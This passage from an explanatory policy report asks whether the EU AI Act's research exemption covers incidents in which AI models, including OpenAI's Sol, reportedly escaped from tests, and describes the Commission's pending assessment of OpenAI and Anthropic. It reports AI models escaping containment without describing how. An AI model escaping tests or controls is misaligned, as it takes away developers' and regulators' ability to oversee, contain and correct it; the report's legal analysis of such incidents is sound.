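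The Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models not yet on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Code of Practice to manage risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The exemption would be harder to use for Sol if OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU when it escaped. In 2023 FLI wanted developers to tell the AI Office about their release plans for systems still in development, which would at least have let the office learn of such models earlier.

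By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. It was preparing to do so that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings, it can still ask the companies to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, but it can no longer order interim measures under the July regulation. In April, FLI had asked the Commission to remove that limit.
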